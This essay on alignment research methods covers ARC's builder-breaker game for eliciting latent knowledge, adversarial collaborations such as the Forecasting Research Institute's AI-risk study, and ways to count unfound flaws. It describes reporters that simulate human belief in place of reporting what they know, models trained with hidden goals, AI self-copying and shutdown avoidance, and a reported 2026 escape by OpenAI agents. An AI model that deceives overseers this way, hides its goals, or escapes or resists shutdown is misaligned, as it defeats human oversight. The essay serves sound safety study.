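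The breaker replies by describing a world in which the predictor and people both use Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities, but with different variables. The predictor might track what is at each point in space, while a person thinks about "the diamond". Training could then produce either of two reporters. The direct translator finds the answer in the predictor's network and converts it into human terms. The human simulator answers with whatever a person watching the video would believe. People are always right about the training cases, so both reporters get perfect scores. If a robber leaves a convincing fake, the human simulator will report that the diamond is safe.

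The builder now tries harder training questions. A trusted person operates the building, tries to fool an observer, and supplies the correct answers. Suppose a human could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, but the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90, so a reporter that copies the observer gets this question wrong. The breaker responds with a better simulator, which checks all 100 weaknesses and passes the training but would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

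The builder then adds a penalty, so that training minimises

errors on the training questions + penalty

Neither reporter makes any errors, so training selects the one with the lower penalty. The builder first penalises complexity. The simulator has to contain a person's whole picture of the world, whereas the translator needs only something like a dictionary. But the breaker can make the predictor enormous. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, the dictionary entry for "diamond" might be longer than the entire human picture, and the penalty would favour the simulator.

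Next, the builder penalises reporters for relying on late steps in the predictor's computation. The predictor should compute that a robber has taken the diamond before it computes what the camera will show, so the translator can stop reading earlier than the simulator. The breaker imagines a robber who rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can infer that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it, so the simulator can answer sooner than the translator.

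Some rounds were less conclusive. When the builder penalised computing time, Christiano and colleagues had only a tentative counterexample, and they thought a clever choice of training questions might still make the penalty work. But they found no strategy they were confident would survive.

### Why one plausible failure is enough

The breaker doesn't have to show that any of these worlds is likely. Christiano and colleagues accept that no real network will reason with one tidy Bayes net, but they hold that if a predictor did work this way, "our training strategy is not allowed to fail". They want a strategy that works however capable the system becomes and whatever it learns, so a single failure shows that a strategy doesn't meet that standard.

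ARC sets a high standard for alignment methods because one that works on human-level systems might fail on more capable ones soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. The standard also makes research faster, because thinking of one way a method could fail is usually easier than predicting how a real network will behave. ARC can therefore reject most ideas without running an experiment.

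The breaker does have to show that the system understood the question, gave a plainly wrong answer, and knew the answer was wrong. A case probably meets all three conditions if the predictor foresees that a fake diamond will fool the camera, but the reporter answers that the real one is still there.

Computer scientists often judge algorithms by their worst case too. They might look for a graph (a set of points joined by lines) on which an algorithm runs slowly. But Christiano (2021) acknowledges in *My research methodology* that they can specify a graph completely, while nobody can fully specify a story about the world. Whether a story is plausible therefore remains partly a matter of judgement.

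### Useful methods that fail the test

A worst-case test can reject methods that would have worked in practice. In *My research methodology*, Christiano used it to rule out his own earlier approaches, amplification and learning from human feedback. ARC acknowledges that its methodology may miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic networks.

Christiano replied that real networks will probably do some simple reasoning among other things, so a method that fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to work on a complicated mixture. Greater complexity makes it more likely that some part of a network behaves well, but less likely that every part does. He also wanted theorists and experimenters to work in parallel, because he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only the experiments would matter.

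Plausible objections can also turn out to be wrong. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a defender of ARC's approach pointed out that people could have raised similar objections to ordinary neural network training. A network doesn't have enough parameters to memorise separately that apples fall, that pears fall and so on, so they could have asked what would determine when it learns an underlying theory instead. Networks learn a great deal anyway, and someone who had insisted on a convincing theoretical answer first might have dismissed the method behind most of modern AI.

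In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. That leaves a 70–80% chance that methods that can't pass ARC's test will last that long, though developers might apply them badly. Christiano calls ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan, but thinks most alignment researchers should work on scientific understanding instead of new methods. On this view, a method that fails the test needs a backup, but companies may still have good reason to use it.

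### The prize contest

In January and February 2022, ARC invited outsiders to play the builder, without requiring them to solve the whole problem. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for a strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had listed, so that the breaker would have to invent a new one. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that ARC hadn't considered and that either was promising enough or took a new idea to break.

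ARC received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, $274,000 in total. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. Several entries contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and they were more alike than it had expected.

| Outsiders' proposal | ARC's counterexample |
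|---|---|
| Reward the reporter if its answers help a second AI system | It can pass on information through made-up answers that nobody can check, for example about the far side of the moon |
| Penalise large changes in the answers when the predictor's state barely changes | A small change in the state, like inserting the word "not", can stand for a large change in the world |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The best compression may itself involve simulating what people believe |
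| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A predictor may start modelling the world in a new way, and simulating people may be easier than translating it |

The results suggest that ARC had anticipated most of what outsiders would propose, which counts against the idea that an agenda's proponents routinely overlook what others can see. But the entrants had learned about the problem from ARC's report, which described it in terms of Bayes nets and two reporters. People who start from the same description may well come up with the same ideas, and someone who thought the description was wrong had little reason to enter.

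Outsiders mostly wrote proposals, while ARC looked for counterexamples and judged the entries. The contest therefore tested how well ARC found flaws in other people's proposals more than in its own. ARC apologised for any mistakes and admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. Some of its counterexamples also needed new pessimistic assumptions about the world. ARC wasn't sure that its counterexample to compression was computationally feasible, although it noted that approximations needing little compute exist in some settings.

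The contest did help people build on one another's work. One winner of an earlier retroactive prize estimated that they would have been about half as likely to think of the winning idea without a comment by Scott Viteri, and suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the money. Viteri then won $10,000 for a separate proposal, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Another winner in that round, Jacob Hilton, later joined ARC and is now its vice-president of research. Hiring a good outside critic strengthens an agenda but also reduces the number of outsiders who can criticise it.

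ARC later offered $5,000 for solving either of two narrower mathematical problems. It received useful submissions but no complete solution.

### Failing to break one's own cipher

In 1998 the cryptographer Bruce Schneier warned amateur designers that anyone can create a cipher they can't break themselves. A designer who fails to break their own cipher may simply have run out of ideas. Cryptographers put more trust in ciphers that many other experts have spent years trying to break.

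This warning applies to ARC's goal, which is to find a strategy for which it can't think of a counterexample despite trying hard. One reader of *My research methodology* remarked that this differs from finding a strategy that has no plausible counterexample. If the builder and the breaker work in the same office, or are the same person, they will tend to miss the same counterexamples.

The warning matters much less when the breaker finds a sound counterexample, because anyone can check it and its soundness doesn't depend on who thought of it. So the method is more trustworthy when it rejects a proposal than when it passes one. In its work on the diamond problem, ARC has mostly rejected proposals. If a proposal did pass, Christiano expected to have convincing arguments for it and some years of failed attempts to break it, but no proof that it was safe. He thought that experiments might still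 reveal unforeseen failures.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, asked why the comparison with that field didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic. Christiano answered that theorists can usually describe possible attacks on a practical system in advance, and that the people who build it tend to have other priorities. He was also less convinced by the comparison because alignment researchers are trying to avoid creating an adversary. People could check his claim about theorists by comparing past security failures with what theorists had written beforehand. Christiano said he might become more pessimistic if he reviewed cases where people's analyses had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways.

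### Deciding which counterexamples count

The philosopher Imre Lakatos described another way to avoid losing such a game. His book *Proofs and Refutations* is about Euler's formula for solids with flat faces,

*V* − *E* + *F* = 2

where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has twice as many of each, which gives 4. In the imaginary classroom where Lakatos sets the discussion, one pupil saves the formula by insisting that the hollow cube isn't a proper polyhedron. Lakatos called this "monster-barring". It can save any formula, but it teaches nobody why the formula holds. He preferred to find the step in the proof that the counterexample breaks and make it a condition of the theorem.

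ARC's rules allow both responses. The builder may argue that the breaker's world is implausible. Christiano may also add an assumption about the world that he thinks makes alignment possible, and discard stories that violate it. If he states the assumption openly, critics can attack it, which is close to what Lakatos recommended. But when one group plays both roles, it decides when to add an assumption and when to give up on the method.

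One of Christiano's examples shows how much depends on this judgement. He imagined an AI system that predicts the world by simulating it atom by atom, which would defeat one of his proposals. He then noticed that this was impossible, because the system's computer would have to simulate itself. That could have rescued the proposal, but he repaired the counterexample, which is the opposite of monster-barring. He changed the story so that the system only used a model of the world less familiar than the one people use, decided that this was probably possible, and went back to improving or replacing the proposal.

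Christiano was slower to give up on amplification. Rohin Shah asked him when a failure story becomes strong enough to justify abandoning an approach, and recalled that around 2016 people had raised a difficult case in which the human helpers must translate between two languages but know only one. Christiano replied that he treats a failure story as plausible until someone shows otherwise, and that he probably never had a version of amplification without a plausible failure story. Even so, he thought until mid-2017 that something like it might work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he thought it needed fundamentally new ingredients. He explained that he had moved to applied work for a while and had been unsure what a safe method would have to do. Both explanations are reasonable, but the delay shows that a researcher can know about a counterexample for more than a year before acting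 on it.

Readers also questioned what counts as a clear failure. In the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, Ramana Kumar doubted that a question about the diamond could be unambiguous if no observation would let a person answer it. An ARC researcher admitted that ARC had no precise definition of ambiguity, but argued that it didn't need one to recognise the failures found so far. The researcher added that these counterexamples might have problems ARC hadn't noticed, and invited people to point them out.

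### Assumptions that the game leaves alone

The breaker attacks training strategies within a problem that ARC has already defined. Christiano and colleagues mostly set aside the possibility that people would mislabel some training cases, and used only an appendix to discuss what to do if the predictor contained goal-directed processes of its own. They concentrated on matching the predictor's concepts to human ones, but didn't know whether this was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. If it was 5%, the breaker could defeat every proposed strategy without addressing most of that difficulty.

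In his reply to Soares, Christiano described his habit of arguing against ARC's own plans. This habit may protect ARC against mistakes in its reasoning, but Soares was questioning whether the project addressed the right problem, and more counterexamples about the diamond wouldn't settle that.

### ARC's research in 2026

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards solving the problem or clearly understanding why it was hard. ARC still has no solution. It now hopes to explain how a network produces its behaviour, use that explanation to predict what the network will do in new situations, and train against predicted bad behaviour.

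*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes a more concrete goal for this work. Researchers usually estimate a network's average behavior by running it on many random inputs. But if a model causes a catastrophe on one input in ten million, a million tests have only about a 10% chance of including such an input. ARC wants to calculate these averages from the network's internal structure, at least as efficiently as sampling does. It has done this for some simple networks with random weights.

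ARC has opened a contest to improve its estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes in the later rounds. Anyone can check an estimate by running a small network on enough inputs, which is much easier than agreeing on whether a story of failure is plausible. ARC therefore has less room to choose which failures count than it had in 2022. The contest can't show whether good estimates for random networks will help align trained ones.

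ARC has also publicised criticism of its plan. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, Hilton (2025) recommended a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, about obstacles to finding and using explanations. When an outsider criticised Hilton's overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, for aiming at a universal theory instead of something more modest, the reply called this probably the best critique of the agenda in years.

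In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), an ARC researcher listed the gaps in ARC's current plan. ARC had no non-trivial example in which it fully understood how to identify structure in a network and use it to improve an estimate, and the researcher said that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". Nobody at ARC seemed able to spell out how to detect that a model was behaving well for the wrong reasons. ARC had also recently spent very little time on what a system should be aligned to.

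A counterexample from the 2022 contest still limits the plan. ARC defeated several proposals there by imagining a human simulator scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could recognise it. The researcher raises the same possibility for a whole network, whose finished weights might reveal nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC hopes to get around this by watching the structure form during training. A record of counterexamples can therefore be useful long after the original proposals have failed.

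Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. He gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The plan depends on two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network. These are modest odds for an agenda's leader to publish, though he also argues that few other opportunities are as good, and he was trying to recruit people when he wrote that. In November he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow down. Christiano sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months if its bets fail.

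## Adversarial collaboration between people who disagree

ARC's researchers mostly decide for themselves which counterexamples count against their proposals. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand which results would count against each side. Nobody seems to have tried this with two alignment agendas, but one project used it on a dispute about how dangerous AI is.

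### The procedure

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, published a protocol for psychologists and tried it on a dispute of their own. It works roughly like this:

1. Someone who wants to attack a rival's paper proposes a joint study instead. The two sides settle what they disagree about and choose an arbiter they both trust.
2. They design a first experiment. Each side looks for results that would change its mind at least a little, and says how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter writes this down.
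3. They accept in advance that the first experiment won't settle the matter, and each side may propose one more.
4. The arbiter controls the data, and may publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating.
5. Everyone signs the same paper. If they still disagree, each side adds its own discussion, at a length agreed beforehand.

Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig disagreed about Linda, a fictional woman who cared about social justice as a student. People tend to think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The same mistake can appear when different groups estimate how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. Kahneman thought people judged how well a description suited Linda and ignored the logic. Hertwig thought many of them misread "bank tellers and feminists" as including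 women who were only one of the two, much as "friends and colleagues" can include friends who aren't colleagues.

Hertwig proposed a clearer wording, "bank tellers and are feminists", and predicted that it would eliminate the mistake, while Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data.

| Average estimate out of 100 | Experiment 1: one unrelated item | Experiment 2: no unrelated items | Experiment 3: five unrelated items |
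|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Both, worded with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Both, worded with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

In the first experiment, students also estimated how many of the women were high school teachers, and Kahneman's prediction held. Hertwig suspected that this extra item had affected the answers, so the second experiment left it out, and the mistake disappeared with the clearer wording. Kahneman then suspected that people reason more carefully about a single item and asked for a third experiment with five extra items, in which the mistake came back.

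Hertwig and Kahneman each looked for a fault in the result he disliked, as people usually do. Under the protocol, each then had to test his objection with an experiment. Their experiments showed that the extra items mattered, which neither had expected. Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording was only part of the explanation, and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes avoid the mistake. They still disagreed about why. According to FORRT, a replication published in 2021 reproduced the mistake with Linda but found no support for the idea that ambiguous wording causes it.

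The three researchers had called their method new. A few months later, an *Erratum* (2001) reported that Edwin Locke had written to say the method was good but not new, because he had done something similar with two rivals, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests, gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the groups hadn't argued for long enough or that the experts hadn't known the best arguments.

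FRI tested these suspicions in a study in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the study in 2024, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. FRI recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited 11 people it expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%, including AI safety researchers. Staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funded the study, recommended some of the concerned participants.

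The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This was defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. Over eight weeks, participants argued on a private forum and had a video call every fortnight with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

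The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so they did not clearly move towards the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of those six gave the same reason, which had little to do with the sceptics: governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

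### What would have changed their minds

Participants also looked for cruxes, which in this study meant questions about events by 2030 whose answers would shift people's estimates of the risk. They and the researchers came up with about 250. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four. For each question, they estimated how likely a "yes" was and how high the risk would be if the answer were "yes", and the researchers used these estimates to work out the risk if the answer were "no".

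The best question for bringing the sides together was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It was the strongest crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. In one fairly typical pair, the sceptic (alias Blake) put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant (alias Yael) put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. The gap would shrink to about 19 points if evaluators didn't find these abilities, but grow to about 30 if they did, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly change.

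Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance that evaluators would find the abilities. The expected gap is therefore

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

That is only about one point less than before. On the researchers' own measure, which uses a logarithmic scale, the reduction is about 5%. Other questions reduced the disagreement less, or would be expected to increase it. The table shows each group's median estimate of the risk after a "yes" and after a "no", and the median effect on the disagreement across all 121 pairs.

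| Event by 2030 | Concerned: if yes / if no | Sceptics: if yes / if no | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% | 5.4% smaller |
| The computing power needed for a leading result falls a hundredfold within a month | 32% / 23.1% | 0.3% / 0.1% | 1.4% smaller |
| Superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk reaches 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% | 0.6% smaller |
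| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% / 23.8% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 2.0% larger |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 10.3% larger |

For the concerned group, the most informative question about events by 2030 was whether the five researchers (Christiano, Soares, Nanda, Ngo and Shah) would change their minds, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered it would not have changed their own views at all. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this was simple deference. They think participants expected people they trusted to change their minds only if strong new evidence appeared, and didn't expect the same of people whose reasoning they thought was poor.

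Low estimates also limit how much people can expect any one question to change their view. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of believing 1% already averages out at 0.1%. The sceptics could still change their minds a lot, but only if something they considered very unlikely happened.

### Why they barely moved

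Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main problem, since each side could summarise most of the other's arguments. A reader commenting on the institute's summary noticed an important exception: the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left out the argument that humanity will survive only if many things go right. The sceptics themselves argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong. Participants who missed the opposing argument may have understood the other side's individual points without seeing why they led to such a different estimate.

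The researchers concluded that differences in long-term expectations mattered more to the disagreement than anything likely to happen by 2030. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at most economically valuable thinking by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic not until 2450. When the researchers asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the median probabilities were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

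The researchers saw a difference in worldview behind these forecasts. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans had driven many less intelligent species to extinction. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would survive alongside something smarter than they are. The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted evidence of AI systems doing dangerous things.

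Another commenter asked whether the concerned group trusts long arguments on every subject or only on this one. If it's only on this one, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they are attached to. But another reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on a longer argument, whatever they think of long arguments in general. Running the same study on another topic would help separate these explanations. Rosenberg and colleagues also mention motivated reasoning as a possibility, and their results can't rule it out for either side.

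The choice of participants probably made agreement less likely. The sceptics had already taken part in a tournament that rewarded persuasive arguments and ended it with estimates below 1%, so they may have been unusually hard to convince. The study also had only 22 participants, too few to show how often such discussions fail.

Forecasting accuracy has not settled the argument either. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of the 2022 questions, which covered several kinds of risk, and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress on one question about AI. The superforecasters expected a system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in 2025.

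The FRI study is closer to alignment than most of the psychological evidence, because some participants were AI safety researchers. But they were arguing about the level of risk, not agendas. Two people can both put the risk at 20% and still disagree about whether debate or interpretability would reduce it. The study also didn't count flaws in anybody's work, so it provides no direct evidence about the critique gap.

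### Joint tests in other fields

Consciousness researchers have tested two rival theories with experiments. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on tightly connected networks, mostly at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the front of the brain is central to this. Before the experiments, supporters of both theories agreed on predictions. The Cogitate Consortium published the results in *Nature* in 2025.

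The consortium recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at images. Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised while an image was visible, but the consortium did not find this. Workspace supporters had predicted a burst of activity when the image disappeared, but this was mostly absent. Other predictions from each side held up. Neither side gave up its theory, and they kept arguing about how much the failed predictions mattered. After the first results came out in 2023, more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

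*The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from a separate adversarial collaboration called INTREPID, suggests one reason such tests settle so little. In a young field, rival theories often try to explain different things. To get a prediction from every theory, researchers may have to add assumptions they aren't confident in or test only a side issue. If the prediction fails, supporters can drop the added assumption and keep the theory. Alignment has the same difficulty because agendas differ about what the main problem is.

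In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. When they asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34% of the answers were yes, 24% were no, and about 41% were some version of "it's complicated". Participants rarely gave up their original theory, but many came to understand better when each side was right. These are participants' own accounts of projects they had spent a lot of time on, so they may be somewhat flattering.

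Adversarial collaboration sometimes leaves both sides with less to argue about. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2026) examined whether people's political ideology predicts how readily they update their beliefs. The effects were very small and not fully consistent, and the researchers advised psychologists to stop making broad claims about these effects.

Designing a test that both sides accept takes a lot of work, and AI may be able to do some of it. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, examines a dispute about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The researchers used language models to extract each camp's claims, identify the main disagreements and draft experiments, and then refined the experiments. In two preregistered experiments, participants overestimated the share even more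 when the faces belonged to a group that was also a minority in the participants' own community. After the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses moved closer together.

This outcome is more encouraging than FRI's, but the camps disagreed about something they could measure directly. The researchers also did not compare AI assistance with the ordinary method, so the models may have made no difference. They hoped a model could act as an impartial observer, but alignment researchers would have more reason to doubt its impartiality, because the companies that build the best models also employ many of the people in the dispute.

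### A test between two alignment agendas

Debate and interpretability would be reasonable candidates for a joint test, because researchers hope both can reveal when a model is hiding something. Suppose a debate researcher predicts that people judging debates between two copies of a model will detect hidden goals at least as often as people using interpretability tools. An interpretability researcher predicts that the judges will detect them much less often, because both copies have the same goal and the same reason to hide it.

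An arbiter could train a set of models, give half of them a hidden goal, and tell neither side which ones. The two sides would have to agree on how much time and computing power each method gets. They would also need a simple baseline, such as questioning the model, since Google DeepMind's researchers learned little about sparse autoencoders until they compared them with something simpler. If one method classified 80% of the models correctly and the other 60%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 20 points with 40 models and about 9 points with 200.

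Agreeing on what the result meant would probably be harder. A planted goal may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, and today's models may be worse at deception than later ones. A debate researcher who lost could say that debate was never meant for this purpose. Some of the researchers Soares criticised gave that kind of answer, and in some cases they were right. In an adversarial collaboration, they would have to say so before the experiment.

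They would also have to say how much each result would move them, and an arbiter can check whether those answers make sense together:

confidence now = (chance of success × confidence after success) + (chance of failure × confidence after failure)

Suppose the debate researcher is 70% confident that debate will be useful and thinks it has an 80% chance of doing well in the test. If success would raise that confidence to 75%, failure has to lower it to 50%, because 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 50 = 70. A researcher who expects to gain confidence from a success but lose none from a failure has made an arithmetic mistake. The arbiter can point this out before anyone has a result to defend.

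Some alignment disputes would never get this far. Soares expects AI systems to behave well until a sharp left turn, so he and Shah might not find any test on current models whose result they would predict differently. An arbiter might also be hard to find, since most people who know both agendas well have worked on one of them or have friends who work on one.

### Changed minds or better tests

Mellers and colleagues thought a collaboration could succeed without agreement if it produced surprising results and new hypotheses to test. By that standard, the Linda experiments did well, and the FRI study did better than its tiny shifts in opinion suggest. The FRI study showed, for example, that faster economic growth in the next few years, a popular topic in arguments about AI, would not change either side's median estimate.

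This standard is easy to meet, though, because almost anyone who spends months on a project can say they learned something. Counting changed minds is stricter, but it can treat a move away from the truth as a success. If the risk is close to 0.1%, meeting in the middle would have made the sceptics less accurate.

A fairer test is whether people change their minds by as much as they said they would, and FRI recorded the forecasts needed to check. The median sceptic said they would go from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown by 2030. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 may not meet the exact terms of the question, but it is much closer to the kind of demonstration the sceptics wanted than anything they had seen in 2023. If evaluators find nothing by 2030, the median member of the concerned group would go only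 from 25% to about 23%, a change so small that it would be hard to tell whether they had made it.

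## Institutions that could sharpen self-criticism

A joint test between two agendas takes months of work and needs a willing rival, so most researchers will need easier ways to find flaws in their own work. Anyone comparing these methods needs to know roughly how many flaws each one finds and misses.

### Estimating how many flaws nobody has found

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation can estimate the total number of flaws in an agenda, which the critique gap does not include.

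Suppose an agenda's holders list 12 real flaws and outside critics, working separately, list 20. Eight flaws are on both lists. The critics found 8 of the holders' 12, or two-thirds. If they found two-thirds of all the agenda's flaws, their 20 must be two-thirds of the total:

total ≈ holders' flaws × critics' flaws / flaws on both lists = 12 × 20 / 8 = 30

The holders found 40% of the flaws and the critics found 67%. Together they found 24 different flaws, which leaves about six that nobody has noticed. With lists this short, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from 24 to about 37.

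Software engineers have used this method since the early 1990s to estimate how many bugs their reviewers missed, and their estimates have tended to be too low. The method assumes that critics are as likely to find a flaw the holders missed as any other, but in practice some flaws are hard for everyone to find. Suppose the agenda has 60 flaws, and both groups miss 30 of them because those 30 follow from a premise both accept. The two lists would be the same as if those 30 flaws didn't exist, so the estimate would still be 30. But the holders would have found only 20% of the flaws and the critics 33%, a gap of 13 points.

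A third group with a different background could reveal the problem. If security engineers list 10 flaws and 8 are among the 24 already found, the estimated total is still 10 × 24 / 8 = 30. If only 4 are, the estimate rises to 60, and the first two groups probably share a blind spot.

The estimate can also be too high if holders find mostly technical mistakes and critics find mostly doubtful premises, because few flaws will then appear on both lists. With an overlap of four instead of eight, lists of the same lengths would give an estimate of 60 flaws.

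Both groups would have to finish their lists before seeing each other's, and judges would have to decide which entries describe the same flaw. The count also gives a fatal flaw the same weight as a minor one. Nobody seems to have tried this on an alignment agenda, although two small groups could probably do it in a couple of weeks.

### What a critic needs

Critics find more flaws when they can see more of the work. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what it was. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. One failure is weak evidence, but most outside critics of a company's alignment work have only the kind of access the fourth team had.

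Access achieves little if nobody has to act on what the critic finds. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation carried by The Straits Times, reports that two employees emailed OpenAI's top executives months before the company's agents escaped from a testing ground. The employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time.

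These employees were warning about security, not about an alignment agenda, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other warnings its executives received and rightly rejected. Still, better critics would not have helped here, and the case shows why finding a flaw and correcting it need separate arrangements.

Critics also need some independence from the work and some reward for finding fault with it, and both are hard to combine with access to the work. The people who can see everything are usually colleagues, who may want the project to succeed and will still have to work with its leaders afterwards. Outsiders risk less by criticizing the project, but they see less of it, and few will spend weeks on somebody else's research without some reward.

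### Exercises for researchers working alone

The easiest exercise is to consider the opposite, by asking how one would judge a study if its results were reversed. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston used it in the 1984 experiment on capital punishment and also tested a version on a different task, in which students chose questions to find out whether somebody was an extrovert. People tend to choose questions that would make almost anyone sound extroverted, such as how they would liven up a party. Students chose more balanced questions when the materials drew their attention to the possibility that the person was an introvert.

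Whenever an experiment goes well, an alignment researcher could ask how they would have explained a bad result. If Redwood's classifier had done badly, the team would presumably have looked for a cause other than adversarial training, and the strict setting that produced most of the improvement was an obvious candidate.

Asking researchers to list objections to their own agenda can backfire if they try to list too many. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker reported in 2002 that people who tried to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual outcome had been inevitable, while people who listed only two did not. Those who struggled to reach ten apparently took the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives. A researcher who tries to list 20 objections to their own agenda and runs out after six may wrongly take the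 difficulty as evidence that the agenda is sound.

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem, in which team members imagine that their project has already failed and each writes down why before anyone speaks. A team working on debate as an alignment method might imagine that it is 2029 and developers have abandoned debate. Writing separately stops the first speaker from setting the direction. Because everyone is expected to give reasons for failure, members can raise doubts without seeming disloyal.

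Supporters often claim that this kind of imagined hindsight makes people 30% better at identifying why a project will fail. The claim goes back to a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, who examined the reasons people gave for events but did not test whether those reasons were correct. In a more relevant 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, participants assessed a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did, or listing only its cons. They may have lost confidence because they saw more real flaws, or just because they had spent several minutes imagining a disaster.

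The negotiation experiment is the better evidence for exercises like these. Having students list the weaknesses in their own case removed most of their bias. But those students already had the facts they needed, while a team that shares a false premise does not, and its members could all write honest premortems without mentioning that premise.

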